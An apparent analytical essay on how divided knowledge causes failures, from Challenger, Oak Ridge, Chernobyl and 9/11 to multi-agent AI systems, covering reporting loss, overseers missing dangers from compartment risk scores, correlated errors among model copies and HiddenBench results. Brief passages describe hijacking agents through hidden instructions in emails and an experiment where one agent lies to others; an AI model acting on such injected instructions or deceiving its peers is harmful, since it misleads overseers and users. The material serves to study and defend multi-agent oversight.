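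In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. This time video of the strike circulated widely within NASA, and the shuttle stayed in orbit for 16 days. But NASA treated foam strikes as a maintenance matter, because engineers had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since before the first flight and the agency budgeted for replacing them. When engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing, managers turned them down, partly because the requests had not gone through the proper channel. As at Thiokol, managers wanted proof that the shuttle was unsafe, and the engineers eventually stopped pressing.

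The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan reports that NASA had made real changes after Challenger. It recorded all anomalies so that it could follow trends, and it admitted engineers to every level of the readiness reviews. It also set up a safety office at headquarters, but that office lacked the direct authority the Rogers Commission had asked for, and each center's safety office was still funded by the activities it was supposed to check.

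Better reporting did not save Columbia, because the people receiving the reports had already decided what foam strikes meant. Similarly, the payer in the invoice example could read the whole email and still send the money if it had been instructed to treat changes of bank details as routine.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, while physicists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb itself. The Army deliberately restricted what people at Oak Ridge knew because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's knowledge in one place. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and most workers did not know what the plant was for.

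The physicist Richard Feynman was a young group leader at Los Alamos long before he sat on the Rogers Commission. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalls that Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to see why. At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. They said yes, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

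Three groups each knew part of the problem. The workers knew where the containers were and how they moved them. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed. From this it concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that there was no danger, because the plant would never hold that much purified material. The physicists at Los Alamos knew that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far more effective at splitting uranium. Feynman says that in water, about a hundredth as much material could start a reaction, which would release enough radiation to kill people nearby.

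Feynman then toured the plant and found that things were worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes stacked on the other side of the same wall. The plant could fix the problems fairly simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes further apart.

The Army still wanted to withhold the physics, so a lieutenant told Feynman to give the plant's staff the safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain them. The colonel in charge thought for five minutes and agreed. After the explanation, the staff set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

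This is the clearest case in which combining the information changed what people did, because someone combined it in time and we know how the engineers responded. It also shows a drawback of passing on only instructions. A rule about the boxes in one room might not have covered the boxes behind the wall, but someone who knew why boxes had to stay apart could have worked out that those boxes mattered too.

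Even with explanation, people still missed some problems. Months later, two engineers showed Feynman the blueprints for a new plant they had designed so that no single stuck valve could cause an accident. He could not read the symbols, so he pointed at one to find out whether it was a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings and told him that he was right, there was a problem.

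Feynman told these stories in an entertaining talk about thirty years later, and he is the hero of most of them, so some details may be unreliable. His other example of the benefits of openness is less convincing. A group of young Army recruits at Los Alamos ran calculations on IBM machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman was allowed to tell them about the project, they finished nine in three months. But he had also replaced a supervisor distracted by the machines, and the group had begun running several problems at once. Better morale probably helped, but it's hard to say how much of the ninefold improvement came from telling the recruits about the project.

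### The shutdown flaw at Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 had a flaw in its emergency shutdown system. Its control rods absorbed neutrons, so lowering them into the core was supposed to stop the reaction. Most rods had graphite attached below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, so the reaction in the lower part of the core briefly grew stronger. With nearly all the rods withdrawn, an emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power.

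The Soviet designers knew about this effect. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, includes the findings of a Soviet state commission. The commission found that engineers had observed the effect in late 1983 while starting up two reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded.

On the night of the accident, the operators were running a test with almost all the rods withdrawn, which broke a rule about the minimum number of rods, or the equivalent, that should remain in the core. The computer that calculated this number was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so. The operators understood the rule as a way to keep power evenly distributed, and did not know that breaking it could make the reactor unstable. They knew how they had arranged the rods, but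 lacked the designers' knowledge of what could happen if someone pressed the shutdown button with the rods in that position.

According to the IAEA, the chief design engineer told the other plants about the flaw and said that restrictions on withdrawing the rods would follow. Nobody imposed them, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

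An earlier accident involved something closer to deliberate secrecy. In 1975 a reactor of the same type at Leningrad was damaged and released radioactivity. The Soviet state commission later found that experts knew at the time that the reactor's design was to blame. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, and the people in charge of operating such reactors did not learn the real cause.

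Operators who knew the shutdown system could raise the power would have had a strong reason to leave more rods in. The Soviet commission thought the changes proposed after the 1983 tests might have prevented the accident. The IAEA's advisers were more cautious because nobody knows for certain what started the final surge. The reactor also had other weaknesses that could have caused almost the same accident. The advisers also criticized the operators for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power.

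Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, disputed much of this in a reply published by Nuclear Engineering International. The advisers had wanted the staff to understand a related hazard, in which boiling in the core strengthened the reaction. Dyatlov answered that operators would then know why they had died, but that it would have been better to build the reactor to its design standards. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but his point is a good one. Informing people about a hazard is a poor substitute for removing it when removal is possible. In the invoice example, a firm that blocks all payments to unverified accounts does not need the payer to understand fraud.

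### Need-to-know before September 11, 2001

US intelligence agencies also divided information deliberately. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 final report described several cases in which one office held a clue that another could have used. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not put them on the watchlist that might have kept them out. FBI agents investigating al-Qaeda's October 2000 attack on the destroyer USS Cole would have had good reason to look for both men, but the FBI began searching for Mihdhar only in late August 2001. On September 11 he and Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

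One obstacle was the wall, a set of rules that restricted how intelligence could reach criminal investigators. When the search for Mihdhar began, an FBI analyst told an agent on the Cole case that he could not take part because the information had come through intelligence channels. The Commission found this was a mistake, since agents could have pursued Mihdhar under the existing criminal case. Staff had come to treat the wall as broader than it was. A written rule is therefore an unreliable guide to what people withhold, even when they are trying to follow it.

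The Commission thought that finding the two men would have taken luck as well as skill. If the FBI had found them, it could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and their detention alone might have derailed the plot.

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned in a memo that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at US flight schools. The following month, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behavior had alarmed his instructors. The 9/11 Commission did not believe that circulating the memo more widely would have uncovered the plot, but it thought the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui's case more seriously. This is a more modest kind of joint fact, in which one piece of information makes another look important without revealing the answer.

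The Commission objected to need-to-know mainly because the rule requires someone to know in advance who will need a piece of information. That is often possible for a routine task but much harder for a joint fact, because whoever decides on access would already have to suspect the connection. The Commission recommended that agencies weigh the risk of disclosure against the harm of withholding, and give their staff incentives to share.

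### The leaks of 2010

The agencies did share more, but this also exposed more information to leaks. The State Department, for example, put a large collection of diplomatic cables on a classified military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of these cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports, and gave them to the website WikiLeaks.

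The State Department then disconnected its cable database from the military network. In October 2011 President Obama issued Executive Order 13587, which kept information sharing as a goal but required agencies to set up programs to detect insider threats. The government had gone from withholding too much information to sharing it with few checks, and these measures partly reversed that change.

Manning's case is a serious objection to simply removing an organization's compartments. One person with broad access can do great damage, and so can an AI agent with broad access if someone hijacks it with a hidden instruction. But an analyst seldom needs a quarter of a million documents to connect two clues. A system could let analysts search widely while limiting how much they can copy. It could also search for connections itself and show analysts only the relevant items.

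Compartments don't stop every spy either. When his wife died, Feynman traveled to Albuquerque in a car borrowed from his friend Klaus Fuchs, who was using it to carry secrets out of Los Alamos. The Army's rule could not have stopped Fuchs, because he was a physicist who had access to the secrets, but it did reduce the number of people who could have passed them on.

### Limits of accident inquiries

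All these inquiries began with a failure, but NASA had completed 24 shuttle flights with much the same division of knowledge before Challenger was lost. The cases show that divided knowledge sometimes precedes disaster, but not how often it does or whether the organizations would have been safer without their barriers.

Hindsight makes the important information easy to find. Investigators who know that an O-ring failed can search years of records for O-rings. NASA's engineers dealt with anomalies on many parts of the shuttle after every mission, and most of these never caused an accident. Vaughan therefore tries to reconstruct events in the order people experienced them. This helps explain their decisions, but it can't establish what they would have done if they had known one more fact.

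Secrecy can also mislead the inquiries that investigate it. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers relied on a Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident that blamed the operators and did not mention the flaw in the control rods. Western analysts later suggested that there was such a flaw because the published power surge was hard to explain without one, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. By 1992 the advisers had concluded that several of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule. They still thought the operators had acted badly, but they placed much more weight on the reactor's design.

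The people in these cases also had motives and weaknesses that AI instances may not share. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. One of them, Robert Lund, had supported the engineers until his superior told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The teleconference ended after 11 p.m., after a long day. A language model instance has no career to protect and does not get tired. It may fail to raise a concern for other reasons, such as instructions that discourage it from interrupting a task, but an inquiry into human conduct can't establish how common such failures are.

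### Air traffic control

Because accident inquiries examine failures, Vaughan also studied air traffic control, which usually succeeds. It divides its work finely. Each controller is responsible for one block of airspace and passes aircraft to the next controller, who is often in another building. Like NASA, the system has long been short of money and under pressure to keep to a schedule. Vaughan observed and interviewed controllers at four facilities in New England between 2000 and 2017 and asked why the system had mostly stayed safe.

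Much of her answer concerns what happens at the boundaries. Controllers have the same basic training and do the same kind of work, so the person receiving an aircraft understands what the sender is doing. A receiver who has no room can refuse by saying "unable", and the sender must then hold the aircraft in airspace that may already be crowded. This causes stress and frequent arguments. But the planes keep moving, so the controllers have to settle each dispute quickly, and in doing so they learn about each other's problems.

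Air traffic controllers in the same room pick up a lot that nobody formally tells them. They traditionally sat elbow to elbow in small, dark rooms where they could hear one another. In 2004 the Boston radar facility and a smaller one from Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into a large, bright room with wider workstations. The official plan kept all the formal channels of communication but damaged an informal one that the work depended on, because controllers now struggled to hear each other. Supervisors also could not reach them quickly, since the central ring of desks had only three openings. A group of controllers and managers later split the ring into two smaller ones with four exits each.

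The comparison between air traffic control and NASA is useful but imperfect. Airliners are standardized, whereas every shuttle flight was partly an experiment. A controller who misjudges something often finds out within minutes, while NASA could go years before a mistaken judgment about O-rings had consequences. Controllers also have a union and, since the 1990s, a legal right to take part in designing new equipment. Any of these differences might explain part of air traffic control's better record.

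Still, air traffic control is strong evidence that finely divided work need not hide dangers. A controller who is handed an aircraft can question or refuse the handoff. The payer in the invoice example, by contrast, received four fields from the reader and could not send them back to ask why the account number had changed.

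## Theory: what is lost when separated agents report only summaries

The payer in the invoice example received four fields from the reader. Other designs pass on even less, such as a choice from a fixed list or a risk score. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows that accuracy alone does not make such summaries safe, because two agents can each report exactly the right probability while their reports together contain no information about the answer.

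### Two correct reports about a connector

In Chu and Shen's simplest example, a customer orders a part with one of two connector types, A or B. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, and the type that arrives is independent of the type ordered. Neither agent may reveal the type it knows, and each may report only the probability that the order and the delivery match.

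An agent that sees an order for type A knows that the delivery is equally likely to be A or B, so it reports 50%. It would report the same if the order were for type B. The agent that sees the delivery also reports 50%, whichever type arrives.

| Ordered | Delivered | First report | Second report | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| A | B | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | A | 50% | 50% | No |
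| B | B | 50% | 50% | Yes |

An overseer who receives only the reports can't tell these four cases apart. Better estimates would not help, because 50% is the correct probability given what each agent knows. But if each agent sends the letter A or B instead, the overseer knows the answer for certain, and the message is shorter than "50%".

### The reporting loss

Chu and Shen measure what a set of reports leaves out by comparing the best possible forecast from the reports with the best possible forecast from all the evidence. Y is the outcome, U is everything the agents know privately, S is what they all know, and P is the list of probabilities they report. Chu and Shen assume each probability is exactly right given that agent's own evidence, so any loss comes from the reporting format, not from poor estimates.

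They score forecasts by logarithmic loss. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened receives a penalty of −log p. The penalty is zero for someone who was certain and right, and log 2, or about 0.69, for someone who said 50%. The lowest average penalty that a given body of information allows is the conditional entropy, written H, which measures how much uncertainty remains once you have the information. The reporting loss is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reports, minus the uncertainty that remains after reading the evidence itself:

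H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much more you could learn about the outcome from the agents' private evidence after reading all their reports. The two sides are equal because the agents compute their reports from the evidence, so someone who has the evidence learns nothing more about the outcome from the reports.

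For the connector, the reports are always 50% and 50%, so the overseer learns nothing from them. Its remaining uncertainty is −½ log ½ − ½ log ½ = log 2. With the full evidence the uncertainty is 0, because the two connector types together determine the answer. The reporting loss is log 2 − 0 = log 2, or one bit, which is all the information available about a yes-or-no question with even odds.

### Sensors, where probabilities are enough

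Sometimes reporting only probabilities loses no information. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. Everyone sees the result of a shared inspection, and each of three agents also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. The sensors err independently, so once you know whether the machine is faulty, one sensor's reading doesn't help you predict the others.

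Suppose the inspection, which is right 75% of the time, indicates a fault. That alone makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. A private reading that agrees with the inspection multiplies the odds by 7/3, and one that disagrees multiplies them by 3/7. If two sensors agree with the inspection and one disagrees, the true odds are 3 × 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%.

The overseer can recover this figure from the agents' reports, which are 87.5%, 87.5% and 56.25%, or odds of 7, 7 and 9/7. Their product is 63, but this counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing twice by 3, the odds from the shared inspection, gives 7. In general, with n agents, the overseer multiplies the reported odds and divides by the shared odds n − 1 times. Multiplying without this correction would give a risk of 98%, and averaging the three reports would give 77%.

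The connector case does not meet the condition that makes this work, because if you know that the parts match, the ordered type tells you the delivered type exactly. The danger depends on whether the two types match, and neither agent's probability describes that.

### How closely the models followed the theory

Chu and Shen tested these predictions on three fairly small open-weight models, two Qwen and one Gemma. In the sensor task, corrected pooling with either Qwen model gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. Gemma got some of its own probabilities wrong and did slightly worse.

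A more detailed version of the connector task added capacity and temperature requirements. Pooled probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases for all three models. When a fixed rule forwarded the underlying specifications to a model, the model was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported their local probabilities exactly, so the 16 errors came from the probability format.

Even 44 is less impressive than it looks, because an overseer who ignored the reports and always answered "incompatible" would be right at about the same rate. Most random pairings of an order and a product fail on at least one requirement, so that answer is correct for 46 of the 64 possible pairings.

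The most demanding test varied the reporting loss in steps. Each of two agents had a noisy sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit binary code. Whether the digits matched was a clue to the machine's state, but either digit alone was not. Across nine settings, the larger Qwen model's penalty for pooling probabilities was within 0.020 nats of the predicted loss (nats are the unit for natural logarithms, and the connector's loss is 0.69 nats). In three of these settings, the full evidence left the same uncertainty, yet the reporting loss ranged from 0.07 to 0.39 nats. Two problems can therefore be equally hard for someone with all the evidence, even though one is much harder for someone with only summaries. The smaller Qwen model matched the predictions less well because it also misjudged probabilities and misread evidence.

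Chu and Shen could calculate the right answers because these tasks are artificial and have known odds. They suggest HiddenBench, a benchmark in which agents must pool scattered facts, as a next step.

### Asking before answering

Sending all the facts would avoid the reporting loss, but it may use a lot of resources or be unsafe. It is often enough for one agent to ask a question first.

In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has an error code and another has a manual listing whether the machine needs service for each of K codes. If the agent with the manual must send its message first, it doesn't yet have the code, so a reliable message has to cover practically the whole manual, which takes on the order of K bits. If the other agent sends the code first, that takes about log₂ K bits, and the reply takes one. For a manual with 1,024 entries, the total is 11 bits instead of roughly a thousand.

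With messages limited to 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases for both Qwen models. A fixed rule that sent as many entries as would fit was right in 74. When everyone could see the code from the start, both methods scored 100, so the advantage came from learning which entry mattered. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compressed a small manual enough to fit into one message. Asking also used more computation, because it took three calls to the model instead of one.

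The models did not always ask. Gemma left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and overall it did no better by asking than by sending entries blindly. The smaller Qwen model occasionally omitted the code too. In 17 of the 18 cases where this omission led to an error, the model making the final decision gave its wrong answer with complete certainty, although it had never received the question.

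The lookup task is also easier in one respect than recovering most joint facts, because it is clear from the task that the agent with the code needs something from the manual. The payer had an ordinary-looking account number and no reason to ask about the tone of an email. CaMeL's privileged model writes all its questions in advance, so a surprising answer cannot lead to another question.

### Risk scores from separate compartments

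Suppose a company has each compartment send an overseer a single risk score. If the danger is structured like the connector example, the overseer can miss it no matter how accurate the scores are. Adding compartments would not help unless one of them had access to both facts.

Testing the scores would not reveal the problem either. Half of the deliveries that an agent rates at 50% do match, so an auditor who compared its scores with the outcomes would find them perfectly calibrated. A company could audit every compartment this way and find nothing wrong, even though its overseer can't see the danger.

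In practice, overseers can also miss dangers that they could infer from the reports. Suppose one agent pauses the nightly backup on one night in twenty, and another independently deletes old database records on one night in twenty. Each action is routine, but if both happen on the same night, a mistake in the deletion would be permanent. Each agent, when it is about to act, correctly reports a 5% chance that both will happen that night. An overseer who investigates only reports above 10% will do nothing on the one night in 400 when both do.

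A perfect reader could tell from two scores of 5% that both agents are about to act, because an agent with nothing planned would report 0%. The reporting loss is measured for a reader who makes the best possible use of the reports, so here it is zero. It is therefore a minimum, and an overseer who applies a simple threshold, or who receives "low" instead of 5%, will usually lose more.

The theory can't establish how many real dangers have this structure. Many frauds leave several signs, each slightly suspicious, and scores then work much as they do for the sensors. The invoice is a mixed case. The email was odd enough to deserve a raised score by itself, but it was urgent because a payment depended on it.

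### A controller with the wrong picture

Safety engineers have a related theory that starts from decisions instead of probabilities. Nancy Leveson of MIT set it out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) after studying accidents in which every component had worked as designed. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, chooses actions based on its process model, which is its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. It uses feedback to keep this picture up to date.

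Leveson (2026) explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that accidents can happen when a controller's picture differs from reality, for example because feedback is wrong, late or missing. The controller may then follow its instructions exactly and still cause harm.

Her main example is a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, while operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance. None of the safety equipment failed. An automatic system shut the line to the flare to keep liquid out, as designed, but this also trapped gas in the reactor. The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat.

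Both the operators and the designers believed that the liquid being heated could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The new catalyst had already caused similar incidents, though no explosions, at other Shell sites. Leveson leaves open whether the people who analyzed the hazards at Moerdijk ever heard about those incidents.

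In these terms, a barrier between AI instances cuts off feedback. The payer is a controller that knows only what four fields tell it about the supplier. An engineer could look for such problems with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. The analyst first identifies the losses to avoid and maps who controls what and who receives which feedback. The analyst then lists the actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and asks how a controller might come to take them. For the payer, one unsafe action is paying an account that the supplier does not own. An analyst who asked what feedback would reveal this would be led fairly directly to the email.

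*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to people overseeing an AI system. It lists many ways the overseer's understanding can go wrong, including partial or manipulated feedback and mistaken beliefs about what the AI can do. It leaves systems with several AI agents for later work, so applying its analysis to compartments is an inference, though a small one. It also acknowledges that no method of this kind guarantees finding every hazard. A designer can use STPA to find what a barrier hides only if somebody thinks of the unsafe action.

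### Copies that could share everything

People summarize for one another because they can't copy what they know into someone else's head. AI instances may be able to copy what they know to each other, and some writers expect this to make organizations of AIs far better informed than human ones.

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel contrasts a human chief executive, who depends on filtered reports and dashboards, with an AI one, which could send out thousands of copies of itself and then absorb what all of them had learned. The copies could exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting them into words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". The firm would act much more like a single mind. Patel is describing future systems that can do nearly anything a person can, and he gives only a 25% chance that such firms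 will work roughly this way.

If Patel is right, structural secrecy might be a human problem that AI will overcome. Some evidence already supports him. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) compared one agent that served a whole group of users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In all four test environments, which included a shared computing budget and a group food order, the single agent produced better results for the group. However, each separate agent also served a different user, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing knowledge.

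But the ability to share does not help if a safeguard forbids it. The Army could have told Oak Ridge about slow neutrons at any time. Similarly, a quarantined reader is meant to keep the actor from absorbing what the reader has seen, which may include an attacker's instructions. Exchanging internal representations would increase that risk, because ordinary software can check a four-field form but has no comparable way to check a mass of numbers from inside a model.

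Large teams of copies do not currently work like one mind, even when their designers want them to cooperate. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that together wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in a separate sandbox without internet access and shared its work through a common database and code repository. Claude's first attempts at an earlier project failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

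The 1,000 agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, but each still had to decide what to write down and what to look up. Together they produced about two billion tokens, far more than one instance could fit in its context.

A model can also receive all the information and still fail to use it. When Chu and Shen sent the larger Qwen model a complete manual of 1,024 entries in compressed form, it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. The failure was easy to fix, since the model got all 25 right when they let it reason for longer, but it happened even with one small table and a clear question. Patel suggests in a footnote that copies might do better to keep communicating through a narrow channel, because having to compress what you know can turn it into insight.

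Patel's essay also suggests that even if sharing let the AIs running the firm know everything, its shareholders would still know roughly nothing. Human overseers would have the same problem. If a thousand copies merged into one mind, people would still see it through reports, and information lost between the AI and its overseers could matter more than information lost between two copies.

### Errors that copies have in common

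When designers allow full sharing, a second opinion loses some of its value. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that agents differ only in their context, their surrounding software and the underlying model. When these are the same, much of their behavior is too. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents sharing a job queue all tried to get ahead by sending requests many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

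Copies also make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. By a standard formula, n answers whose errors have correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers, so 30 answers from one model are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1.

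Li and Hai (2026) found a similar result in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, where 28 models judged whether claims, solutions and programs were correct. Errors in repeated votes by one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking the majority of three such votes barely improved the results.

They also show that correlation limits how accurate a majority vote can be, however many voters take part. If each voter is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large majority vote is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When each voter is right 80% of the time, adding independent voters shrinks the error toward zero, but at a correlation of 0.84 the error never falls below about 18%, barely better than a single voter's 20%.

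Using different models helps only partly, because their errors are still correlated. Li and Hai found correlations of about 0.6 between models from different families, which in the same example leaves an error of about 14%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to agree on a wrong answer less than once. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Several of these studies used small or older models. Stronger models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may still be correlated.

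All these correlations come from instances given the same question. They therefore count against full sharing, which would give every copy the same context as well as the same weights. But they also weaken one argument for compartments, because separating a checker from a worker does not make its judgment independent if both are copies of one model. Two copies that see the same four fields in different sandboxes will probably make the same mistake about them.

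Correlated errors, however, matter much less for finding joint facts. Solving the connector problem requires one competent reader who has both facts, and a hundred independent readers with one fact each would not solve it.

### A single point of compromise

Sharing everything also lets an attacker reach every copy of a system through one. If each copy takes in what the others have read, a hidden instruction in one email can reach them all, including those with access to money or code. Leveson makes the related point that backups in machinery offer little protection if a single fault can disable them all.

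False reports that look honest can spread in the same way. Anthropic had an agent make a series of decisions, such as choosing a route, based on reports from four other agents. One of the four sometimes lied, and Anthropic did not warn the agent that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so in principle the agent could detect the lies by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy on the route decisions stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. Better models were less easily misled, but even the best one did not fully compensate for an unreliable source.

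Full sharing would also conflict with the labels that control where data may go, because an instance that had read every file in a company could send its conclusions to almost nobody.

Most joint facts need much less than this. In the connector example, the overseer needs one letter from each agent, and an attacker can't fit an instruction into a choice between A and B. A designer who knows that the connectors have to match can add a field for the type with almost no loss of security. If nobody has thought of a danger, there is no field for it, and the agents would have to notice for themselves that they know something worth passing on.

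## Controlled experiments: whether AI agents can pool divided information

Nobody could have solved Chu and Shen's connector puzzle from the agents' reports, because the agents could report only probabilities. Agents that can write freely to each other can state what they know. Several research teams have tested whether they do, by giving each agent part of the information, letting the agents communicate, and checking whether the group reaches the answer that the combined information supports.

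### Four agents and an evacuation

The best-established test of this kind is the hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus used in 1985 to study how groups discuss a decision. The facts that everyone receives favor a wrong answer, and each of the remaining facts goes to only one member. Members don't know in advance which facts only they have.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the method for language models and built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one of them, four agents play the leaders of a village that must evacuate after heavy rain. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They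 also know that the school at North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the trails there, so North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together mean that the bridge will soon be under water, and the last two mean that the tunnel is blocked, which leaves only the driveway to North Hill. Each pair is a joint fact, like the office closure and the new bank account. An agent that knows only that the river is high can still recommend the bridge, and an agent that knows only about the dam can't tell whether the extra water will reach the bridge.

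Li and colleagues compare how often agents vote correctly after discussion with how often they choose correctly beforehand, when each has only the shared facts and its own. They also compare the votes after discussion with how often a single agent chooses correctly when given all the facts, which shows whether the problem is solvable.

The researchers first tested three tasks on people and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The 96 people worked in groups of four and had 15 minutes to chat online. Each earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group was right. Before discussion 12.5% of them chose correctly, and afterwards 38.5% did, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap for people and a little under a third for the model. Although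 GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, it did worse than they did in groups. The comparison is rough, since it covers only 24 human groups and one model, but it suggests that human groups have much the same difficulty.

### What 15 models did with divided facts

Li and colleagues then ran all 65 tasks on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, ten times each. When the information was divided among agents, they chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

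Results varied widely between models. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for a single copy given all the information. Groups of GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Strong performance alone did not reliably lead to strong performance in a group, and groups of the GPT-5 versions did little better than groups of the smaller, older GPT-4.1-Mini.

Li and colleagues chose tasks on which partial information misleads, so the 30.1% does not estimate how often a divided team gets ordinary decisions wrong. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and selected the other 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 had generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. In most real work, the facts that everyone has will often point the right way. A warning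 matters when they don't, and that is the situation HiddenBench tests.

Larger groups generally did worse. After discussion, GPT-4.1 groups of three were right 51.4% of the time, groups of four 32.1%, and groups of seven 2.3%, which was almost no better than before discussion. Groups of six did better than groups of five, however, and each size above four was tested on only five tasks. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who adds agents to cover more information.

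Longer discussion did not solve the problem either. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds reinforced a wrong consensus.

### Agents that do not ask

A group could fail because its agents can't combine the facts, or because they don't mention them. To distinguish between these explanations, Li and colleagues added everything each agent knew to that agent's first message on 18 of the tasks.

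| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| First message contains all of an agent's facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models nearly always used the facts correctly once they were in the conversation, but had difficulty getting them there. The researchers had not told the agents that others might have different information, and the agents seldom acted as if they had considered this. Weaker models typically agreed with the first plausible proposal. Gemini-2.5-Pro more often remarked that a point was new to it and asked what else was missing.

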